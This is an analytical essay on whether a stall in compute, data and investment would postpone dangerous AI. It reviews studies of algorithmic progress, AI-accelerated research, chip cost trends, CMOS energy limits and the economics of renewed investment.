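| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry massively expands chip and power production | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
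| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. None of the technical conditions has been fully met, but events have made much of the reasoning behind three of them outdated.

In its argument about algorithms, the paper used self-driving cars as an example of a task much easier than AGI that the industry had failed to solve for decades. Waymo now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. According to the company's own analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The paper's warning about rare situations still has some merit. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure.

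Some doubted that AI could learn quickly because people acquire many skills through years of feedback, one attempt after another. Developers have since trained models on enormous numbers of problems in parallel, with a computer checking the answers. This provides quick feedback for much of mathematics and programming, but not for skills whose results take months to appear.

The paper gave cost the lowest probability of any condition, based on an estimate that AGI would probably need within four orders of magnitude of the brain's 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. The language model in the earlier example uses 10^14, below the 10^16 at the bottom of that range. It would need about one H100 even if the chip sat idle nine-tenths of the time, and an H100 rents for a few dollars an hour. So the cost condition already holds for the work such models can do. Setting the probabilities for learning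 and cost to 100% raises the product of all the probabilities to about 6%, which is generous because neither condition holds for all work.

A system could also be dangerous without being transformative in this sense. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that cost and scale are irrelevant to a catastrophe that AI could cause with a single feat, such as designing a lethal virus. Multiplying only their probabilities for the algorithms condition and the five derailment conditions gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 23%. This estimate is crude because they chose the derailment figures for a world with cheap AGI, but it shows how much their strict definition of transformative AGI lowers their overall estimate of 0.4%. They also agree that AGI is possible and could threaten human existence, and they think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

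### Possible, but by when?

The chance that dangerous AI arrives by a given year T, using the hardware available, is a product:

P(arrival by T) = P(a sufficient method exists) × P(someone finds and uses it by T, if it exists)

The brain is good evidence that the first probability is high, but almost no evidence about the second. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew up a timetable of future inventions, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that several, including fusion power, were still missing in 2020. The Sun runs on fusion, which is an existence proof at least as good as the brain. Other predictions have been too pessimistic. In 1920 a *New York Times* editorial declared spaceflight impossible, and the paper retracted it in 1969, while astronauts were on their way to the Moon.

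Existing AI is better evidence than the brain about what could be built in the coming decades, because researchers built it with methods they understand well enough to improve. If dangerous AI needs only a modest improvement on current models, researchers may well be able to build it in today's data centres within a decade or two. When it arrives would be harder to pin down if it needs a method nobody has thought of, since that depends on how fast researchers can find new methods once their compute stops growing.

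## Whether research advances when compute and data stop growing

Premise 2 of the postponement argument is that research on algorithms continues through a stall. Researchers would keep working, but they might achieve much less, because algorithmic progress depends on compute in two ways. They need compute to discover better methods, since they can rarely tell whether an idea works without training models to test it. And many of these methods help only in large training runs, so some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from using a few old ones at larger scale.

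If the world's stock of chips stays flat, researchers can run as many experiments each year as they do now. But they would no longer get the gains that come from making training runs larger. The more past progress depended on those gains, the more a stall would slow research.

### How much of past progress came from scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first published in November 2025 by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, is the most detailed attempt to separate the two. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find the innovations responsible.

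Researchers trained a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text as well as before.

| Modern component | Replaces | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
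| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

The savings also overlap. Multiplying them, along with the gain from the transformer, gives a total of 21.7×, but the team measured a combined saving of 7.9×. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, raise the total to about 76×. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

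Their explanation is that some changes help more as compute grows. Before the transformer, the standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time. The team trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's error falls faster, so its compute advantage grows with scale. On these fits, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies that advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. A transformer with the older components had nearly the same exponent, 0.089, so the later refinements seem to help about equally at every scale.

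The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. Influential advice from 2020 was to use most of any extra compute for a bigger model. In 2022, researchers working on a model called Chinchilla showed that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the old advice wastes little compute in a small run, but the waste grows with the size of the run. Gundlach's team calculated this effect from published formulas instead of measuring it.

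At the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the switch from LSTM to transformer gives a gain of 352×, the Chinchilla rebalancing 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×, for a total of roughly 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be compared in logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) = 88%

So two changes account for 88% of the gain that the team could reconstruct.

That figure comes from extending the curves five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, which used roughly 10^17 FLOP. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485× to nearly 36,000×, though the two changes would still account for most of it. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, so better tuning might also narrow the gap.

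Anson Ho's work produced the 22,000× estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he accepts that scale probably explains a good deal, but warns against relying too much on one paper. He adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this improvement more easily than scale does.

### Progress at a fixed level of compute

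Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by James Tillman, uses figures from an earlier version of the MIT study to compare how fast methods improved with growing and with constant training compute. For frontier models, whose training compute grew, efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, or 1.9× a year. Almost all of that slower improvement came from the one-time switch to the transformer.

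*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) excludes that switch by starting in 2019. It trained small models with each year's public methods and data sets, and found a combined gain from the two of 1.57× a year at 10^19 FLOP. Ho compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. They took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a broad test of knowledge. From this he infers a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

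All three suggest that a limit on the size of training runs would slow progress without ending it. But they hold only training compute constant. The researchers who found these improvements had more chips for experiments every year and could learn from others' much larger runs. In a real stall they would lose both advantages, so these rates are more likely to be too high than too low. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further and model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute, so the two slow down together.

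### Methods that help small models too

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, are more optimistic about progress with frozen compute. They classed four of seven well-known advances as compute-dependent. They estimate that the transformer cuts training compute by a factor of 20 to 50, mixture-of-experts designs by 7 to 11, and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, by about 5 to 7. The fourth, multi-query attention, makes finished models faster to run but saves no training compute. The three compute-independent advances were layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which each cut training compute by a factor of about 1.7, and FlashAttention, which does the same arithmetic two to four times faster by using a chip's memory better.

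They then tested most of these in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A score below 1 means the method needed more compute than the baseline to reach the same result.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
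| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Their case for continued progress depends on the combined gain of 3.5× in the smaller model, but the gain fell to 1.8× in a model roughly twice the size. Two sizes are too few to show whether the gain levels off or disappears in large models.

The figures for the other group have a different problem. At the larger size, both sparse and multi-query attention finished with slightly less error than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their scores should be at least 1. Correcting the figures would probably strengthen the claim that these methods improve with scale.

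Henry Josephson, one of the co-authors, guessed in his newsletter piece for Epoch AI that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain. The two groups disagree about mixture-of-experts, which Gundlach's team counted as a constant 2×. Tillman cites later papers that put it at 7× or 20× in large runs and still rising. If those papers are right, scale accounts for even more of past progress than the MIT study concluded.

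### DeepSeek-V3

Both sides can point to DeepSeek-V3, from 2024. American export controls kept DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from getting the best chips. The model's final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a weaker version of the H100. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s and, according to Sanderson and colleagues, performed no better. DeepSeek needed about an eleventh of the chip time, mainly because it used better methods.

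Josephson points out that the most valuable of those methods work best at scale. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and a developer needs a large cluster with fast connections to hold and train it. A single H800 GPU would have needed 318 years for the final training run. DeepSeek's chief executive also said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem.

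The chip-hour count excludes the experiments before the final run, and some people doubt the published numbers. DeepSeek could also study what richer American companies had already shown to be possible, whereas in a worldwide stall no developer would be ahead with more compute. The case is good evidence that a developer with a large but limited cluster can still make big gains, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a laboratory that has lost its cluster.

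### Whether researchers would change direction

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected that if growth in compute slowed, researchers would put more effort into efficiency and specialised systems. It gave the example of AlphaFold, which made great progress on predicting the shapes of proteins without record amounts of compute. But it thought better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully make up for the slowdown.

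The historical record may understate what such a shift could achieve. While training compute was growing fivefold a year, researchers had little reason to pursue a method that saved money in this year's models but stopped helping in next year's larger ones. In a stall, such methods would be worth pursuing. Ho doubts that many large savings of this kind remain to be found, because researchers would probably have found them already. His objection carries some weight, since companies have reasons to make small models cheaper even during a boom, but they have never had to rely on such savings alone.

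A stall at today's level of compute would also leave researchers many methods to explore. Tillman pictures growth in compute as opening up new pools of methods. Few people have been able to try ideas at the largest scales, so the newest pools are the least explored. Researchers could work through them for years after the stall before good ideas became scarce.

How quickly they could do so depends on how large the experiments must be. Josephson reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that people can extrapolate from small tests and that progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments come close to frontier size. Josephson replies that a "small" test at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most independent researchers can get. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale,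 but don't look good at large scale." Such failures would matter less if frontier models stopped growing, because a method would only need to work at sizes developers could already test.

Final training runs account for only a small share of what developers spend on research compute, so cancelling them would not free many chips for experiments. Developers could free more by serving fewer customers, but they would lose revenue.

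### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

AI systems can now do some of this research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Anthropic has said that it may soon reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already reached it.

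*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But frontier companies' compute was growing quickly throughout the period the report covers. The finding shows that AI labour helps when the supply of chips for experiments is growing, and a stall would end that growth.

Economists have a standard way to describe what happens when one input grows and another does not. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies it to AI research. With equal weights on the two inputs, the formula is

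pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is research compute and L is research labour, human or AI. Both start at 1. ρ determines how well labour can substitute for compute, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows the pace of progress as labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
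|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| near 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The answer depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute (σ), and the evidence is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ in two models. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could achieve a great deal on fixed hardware. The alternative model accounts for the growing amount of compute that frontier-scale experiments need. Its estimate of σ is near 0, which would make extra researchers almost useless without extra chips. A stall would stop that amount from growing, so the same chips could run about the same number of near-frontier experiments each year. That number would still limit how many ideas a very large AI workforce could test at full scale.

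AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. In a stall, using more chips to run them leaves fewer for experiments, unless developers find ways to run the models with less compute. The systems may lose some of their skill when the field changes. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that today's models learned about transformers from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. A newly invented design would have no such literature, so AI systems might fall back below human level at working with it. They could write their own training material, but this would take time and compute.

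The strongest claim about AI-run research is that it could speed itself up indefinitely on fixed hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the condition for this:

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The elasticity a measures how much the output of new improvements changes as existing algorithmic efficiency rises. Historically, this value has been well below 1 in most industries because ideas get harder to find. The elasticity b measures how much research output changes as AI capability rises, and c measures how much capability changes as efficiency rises.

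The condition is met only if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The team used reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and thought it was rising. Their paper came out in September, two months before METR's estimate, so 9% may already be too low. But Forethought notes that if holding training compute constant would halve the speed of progress, the estimated return to research effort would halve too, which could well prevent an explosion.

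The postponement argument requires only that progress continue, which is much less than an explosion. In this model, if a + b × c is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year as improvements accumulate. AI labour makes it more likely that research continues through a stall, even if it cannot make up for all the missing compute.

### When the text runs out

A shortage of data would interfere with experiments less than a shortage of chips would, because researchers can reuse the same data in every test. It would do more harm to the trained models. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress.

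Patel and Han's experiment supports this for small models. They combined training methods and data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newest data set cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest method cut it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the data sets were selections from the same public copy of the web, so the gain came largely from better filtering. If new text ran out, that copy would stop growing first, and developers would eventually run out of useful ways to filter it too.

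Large models may lose less from mediocre text than these results suggest. Patel and Han think large models have enough capacity to learn from text that would crowd out better material in a small model. The models they tested were also far too small to show whether the gain from filtering holds for frontier models.

Developers can train a model on the same text repeatedly, but only up to a point. Strict filtering leaves so little text that they have to repeat it dozens of times to train a large model, and this works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

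Synthetic data, which models generate, can greatly reduce the compute that training requires. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Imitation reproduces existing abilities with less compute, but alone it does not advance the frontier beyond the model being imitated. Forethought adds that purely synthetic datasets often do worse than ones that include some human writing. Companies use synthetic data widely, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can extend a limited supply of text.

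Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces what worked, has made up for more of the shortage. Forethought judges that a lack of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. Patel and Han also credit reinforcement learning with many of the gains of the past two years.

The method itself depends on scale. Millidge explains that it began to work once ordinary training had made models good enough to solve some of the problems by themselves, since training has nothing to strengthen in a model that never succeeds. Tillman cites several studies in which small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. If scaling stalled now, developers would still have models that are good enough for the method to work.

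What AI systems learn still transfers poorly from one kind of task to another, so developers need practice problems for each field. Where a computer cannot easily check the answers, developers pay specialists. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once a system surpasses the best specialists, its developers can no longer collect better examples from people and must have AI produce them, which takes more compute. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is usually easier than solving it.

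The specialists and practice problems that have replaced new text are expensive. Surge AI, one of the firms that supply such material, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and Ho estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data is in the billions. A lack of new text would therefore hurt developers most during a fall in investment, when they would be least able to pay for these substitutes.

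## How much cheaper AI hardware can still become

Premise 3 of the postponement argument is that computing hardware keeps getting cheaper. The stall examples so far assume that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as it did the year before. Recent evidence supports that rate or a slightly higher one.

Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while Nvidia's H100 dominated sales, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell. Three years with one big change of generation are a short basis for a forecast, but performance per dollar also grew 49% a year over the nine years from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300. The GB300 of 2025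 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs roughly 200 times as well, so it does about 37 times as much per dollar.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips released since 2007. Speed per chip at 16-bit precision, where each number takes up 16 binary digits, doubled every 1.43 years. Release prices also doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar grew more slowly, by 41% a year. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips, so the per-dollar figure leaves out about a third of them.

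Both studies use the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which real programs seldom reach. Epoch AI also counts only the cost of the chips, not the servers, cables and buildings around them. If those other costs fall more slowly than the cost of chips, computing in a whole data centre gets cheaper more slowly than the chips do.

### Where the gains came from

Part of the improvement comes from smaller transistors, which let designers fit more circuits onto the same piece of silicon. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres. Progress in shrinking them is slowing. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap that expected the spacing between neighbouring transistors to fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Even if transistors shrank by that ratio in both directions, only 1.6 times as many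 would fit in the same area. A forum post, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, notes that the roadmap has pushed one later target back from 2028 to 2033, but also reports that recent shrinking had gone better than expected. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* expects shrinking to stop at or before key dimensions of 0.7 nanometres.

Specialised circuits gave a larger boost. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, which multiply whole grids of numbers at once. Together with the 16-bit circuits added a year earlier, they made Nvidia's best chips about ten times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has since given less space to 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI does not. A chip designer can make each of these changes only once. Some room for specialisation remains. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that an H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation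 as a bare multiplying circuit would, but removing the extra transistors would reduce the kinds of work the chip could do.

Using shorter numbers is the clearest example of a gain that runs out. Nvidia has advertised a 1,000-fold improvement in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The P100 figure is for 16-bit operations and the B200 figure is for 4-bit ones, which are typically about four times as fast on the same chip. Nvidia's B200 figure is also based on the chip skipping half the numbers because they are zero, which doubles the speed again. Without those two changes, the improvement is about 130-fold. Two more halvings would reduce 4-bit numbers to a single bit, and Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that the formats can keep shrinking. Epoch AI's 49% largely avoids this problem because it is calculated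 by multiplying the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits.

The newest source of speed is packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one processor. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large pieces. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, already makes packages five times the area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call. Larger packages make faster processors but not necessarily cheaper computing, because the buyer pays for the extra silicon. Building a processor from smaller pieces does save some money, because each defect ruins less silicon.

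### Memory is improving more slowly

A chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. Nvidia's data-centre chips store them in separate memory, whose size and bandwidth (the amount of data it can deliver per second) have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. High-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia adopted in 2016, more than doubled the bandwidth of its best chips almost at once, but also made those chips more expensive. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the difference per dollar is very large after ten years.

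| What a dollar buys | Yearly growth | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 40.8% | 31× |
| Memory size | 9.0% | 2.4× |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 2.1× |

Slow memory holds back running a model more than training it. In training, a chip can use each parameter on many tokens after fetching it once. When a model writes text for one user, the chip has to fetch every parameter in use again for each new token, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Serving many users together reduces this waiting, up to a point, because one fetch can serve several users. Slow memory would also hold back reinforcement learning and AI-run research, because both require models to write a lot of text.

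In the earlier example of a stall, hardware improved 1.4× a year, algorithms improved 1.37× a year, and a gap of 1,000× closed in 10.6 years. If only memory bandwidth mattered, hardware would improve 1.078× a year and the gap would take about 18 years to close. The actual time should lie between the two, because developers would redesign their models to fetch less data.

### The limit set by energy

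Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, in which transistors switch electric charge on and off. Each operation turns some energy into heat, and Ho and colleagues estimated how low that energy could go. They counted two costs, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

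Capacitance measures how much charge a given length of wire holds at a given voltage. No one knows the best value engineers will ever achieve for any of the terms, so the paper gives a range for each.

| Quantity, for one 4-bit operation | Range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Transistor switches | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre |
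| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged | 30 to 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest switching energy is about ten times the physical minimum for erasing a bit, because a transistor closer to that minimum would make too many random errors. Today's chips run at roughly 0.7 volts. Their wire capacitance is at the top of its range and did not improve between 2007 and 2022, so the lower values in that range are optimistic.

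If every quantity is set to the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wiring each use a little over 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, which allows about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew values at random many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15. Their figure is lower because in many draws either switching or wiring used much more energy than the other and made up most of the total.

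Comparing this limit with an H100 requires converting it from 4-bit to 16-bit operations. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 4² = 16 times as much energy, so the limit becomes 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12, so the limit is about 207 times higher. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is a 50% chance that efficiency gains end after a further 207-fold improvement. Their results spread by a factor of five either way, which gives a roughly two-in-three chance that the limit is between about 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. That spread reflects only the ranges they chose, so the real uncertainty is larger.

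If the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the middle of the range discussed earlier, and uses 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. The central estimate of the CMOS limit is about six times higher. If that estimate of the brain's computation is about right, energy use alone would not stop ordinary chips from matching the brain.

### From energy to price

An H100 cost about $30,000 in August 2023. Running it at 700 watts for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000 more. These figures give a rough ceiling on how cheap computing can become:

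gain in computing per dollar = $33,000 / (h + $3,000/e)

Here h is the future price of hardware that does the work of one H100, and e is the improvement in energy efficiency. If the hardware became free and efficiency stayed the same, the gain would be 33,000 / 3,000 = 11×. If efficiency also improved 207 times, the electricity would cost $14.50 and the gain would be about 2,300×. At 1.4× a year, progress would reach that ceiling in 23 years, or around 2046. In Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 already does 2.8 times as much per dollar as the H100 did at its 2023 price, which leaves a possible further gain of about 800×.

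The calculated ceiling is too high because hardware will never be free. If the equivalent of an H100 still cost $100, the gain would be 288×, and at $1,000 it would be only 33×. Manufacturing costs could therefore end the decline in prices long before energy costs do. However, the ceiling would roughly double if the price of electricity halved.

### Why another estimate is 40 times higher

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets its default ceiling at 100,000 times the starting level. It relies on the same CMOS paper, so the difference comes from how it derives price from energy.

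| Change in the calculation | Effect | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| H100 figures above | | 2,300× |
| Counts 4-bit operations at the limit but 16-bit operations today | × 16 | 37,000× |
| Electricity costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at the limit | × 10 | 370,000× |
| Spreads the computing over ten years instead of five | ÷ 2 | 180,000× |
| Different starting cost, and rounding | ÷ 1.8 | 100,000× |

The longer period lowers the ceiling because GATE measures operations per year per dollar, and each dollar's worth of electricity is spread over twice as long. GATE's starting point counts only the $40,000 price of an H100, not its electricity, which gives a rounded figure of 10^18 operations per year per dollar.

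The first two adjustments account for most of the difference, and neither is a good reason to expect better chips. Comparing 16-bit operations at the start with 4-bit operations at the end counts a one-time change of number format as hardware progress. With 16-bit operations at both ends, GATE's ceiling would be about 6,000×. The tenfold fall in the price of electricity is an assumption about the energy industry. But GATE allows a range from 1,000× to 10 million×, which includes the lower figure of 2,300×.

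GATE also assumes that progress slows as it nears the ceiling. The growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance on a logarithmic scale, so it has halved by the halfway point. With a starting rate of 1.4× a year, this rule gives the times below.

| Gain over the H100 of 2023 | Steady 1.4× a year | Slowing towards 100,000× | Slowing towards 2,300× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 7 years | 8 years | 8 years |
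| 100× | 14 years | 17 years | 21 years |
| 1,000× | 21 years | 31 years | 51 years |

The rule is a modelling choice, and real chips might improve steadily until they reach the ceiling. Either way, the ceiling makes little difference to the first tenfold gain. It matters mainly if dangerous AI needs hundreds of times more computing power per dollar than developers have now.

### Hardware that could raise the ceiling

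Ho and colleagues left out several technologies that work differently from ordinary CMOS. Some circuits compute with light or the spin of electrons. Others do arithmetic inside the memory, which would also ease the bandwidth problem. Reversible computing, the most radical option, recovers most of the energy that a normal transistor turns into heat.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that energy efficiency could improve about 100-fold within today's technology, and about a million-fold if chips approached the physical minimum for erasing bits. Reversible computing could go further, because that minimum applies only to operations that erase information. For chips that aren't reversible, the million-fold estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out the extra energy that Ho and colleagues think a circuit needs to work reliably.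 The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that reversible computing is unlikely to be worthwhile on Earth, because energy here is fairly cheap and the more complicated designs would cancel much of the saving.

Better energy efficiency alone would also do little to lower the price of computing at present. Electricity was about a tenth of the H100's lifetime cost, so an H100 that used no power would make computing only about 10% cheaper, unless it also cost less to build. A new chip technology would have to compete with factories refined over decades, and developing it would take money that might be scarce in a stall.

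### Whether chip progress would survive a stall

Whether computing keeps getting cheaper depends on companies continuing to design chips and build factories, and spending on AI now funds much of that work. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue from data centres in the quarter that ended in October 2026. At TSMC, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of revenue and smartphones 21%, as 张 reported in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. TSMC is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with its usual four or five, and plans to invest up to $64 billion this year.

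But Nvidia and TSMC have grown so fast that a large fall in revenue would only take them back to where they were recently. If Nvidia's data-centre revenue halved, its total revenue would be $62 billion a quarter, still above the $57 billion of a year earlier. Even at a gross margin of 30%, its gross profit would be twice its operating expenses, which include research and were $9.2 billion. If TSMC's high-performance computing revenue halved, its total revenue would fall by 34%, almost exactly to the level of a year before. Both companies could keep developing new chips after a fall of that size, as long as revenue fell no further.

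A stall would threaten new factories and manufacturing processes more than chip designs. TSMC plans to begin mass production with its next major process, A14, in 2028. It plans to adopt a more precise generation of printing machines in 2030, when its chief executive expects them to be cost-effective for mass production. Each new process is expensive at first. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a recent fall in the company's gross margin to growing shipments of chips made with its newest process. TSMC would probably finish A14 because it is so close, but with fewer customers to share the cost, it would have good reason to delay later upgrades. Phone makers would still pay for smaller transistors, but they have less use for the huge packages and high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

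GATE offers a way to estimate the effect of lower research spending. In its equation, ignoring the ceiling,

growth in hardware efficiency ∝ I^0.14 / H^0.077

where I is yearly spending on hardware research and H is the efficiency already achieved. Halving the spending slows progress by only 9%, and cutting it by nine-tenths slows progress by 28%. Even with flat spending, each tenfold improvement makes further progress 16% slower. The mild effect of spending cuts is doubtful, because the exponent of 0.14 rests largely on data about Stockfish, a chess program, and GATE allows values up to 1. At that value, halving the spending would halve the rate of progress. The falling research productivity behind Moore's law, which Thorstad stresses, is another reason to expect a slowdown if budgets stopped growing.

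A stall could also make chips cheaper for a while by reducing chipmakers' profits. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8%, so hardware that sells for $100 costs it about $25 to supply. If weak demand or stronger competition pushed the margin down to 50%, the same hardware would sell for about $50 and a dollar would buy twice as much, a gain equal to two years of progress at 1.4× a year. Selling at cost would give a fourfold gain, or four years of progress, but would leave nothing to pay for research. Epoch AI counts Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, the TPU v6e does 2.5 times as much per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, although part of the difference may come from the chip's design rather than the lower margin. Such a price cut could happen only once, and it is already included in the 11× gain that free hardware would bring.

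Better hardware helps only those who buy it, whatever happens to prices. A new algorithm can run on every chip a developer already owns, but a more efficient chip doesn't make the old ones any better. If spending stayed flat, developers would still benefit from better hardware through the chips they bought each year, but if they stopped buying chips altogether, hardware could keep improving in the laboratory without adding to the compute available for AI.

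## Whether investment would return after a crash

Premise 4 of the postponement argument is that the incentive to build persists, so somebody keeps paying for chips and researchers. A crash would be a hard test of this premise, because people who had just lost money on AI would have to decide whether to invest more.

### The size of the prize

People worldwide earn roughly $60 trillion a year from their work. Suppose a company could spend $1 trillion now on a project that might produce AI able to do most of that work. If it succeeded, competition would limit the company's profit to 2% of the total, or $1.2 trillion a year, for ten years. The project is worth funding if

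p × V > $1 trillion

where p is the probability of success and V is what the future profits are worth today. V falls if the profits start later, or if investors demand a higher yearly return for taking the risk. The table gives the lowest p that justifies the project.

| Return investors demand | Profits start in the first year | Five years later | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 14% | 22% | 35% |
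| 20% a year | 20% | 49% | not worth it at any odds |

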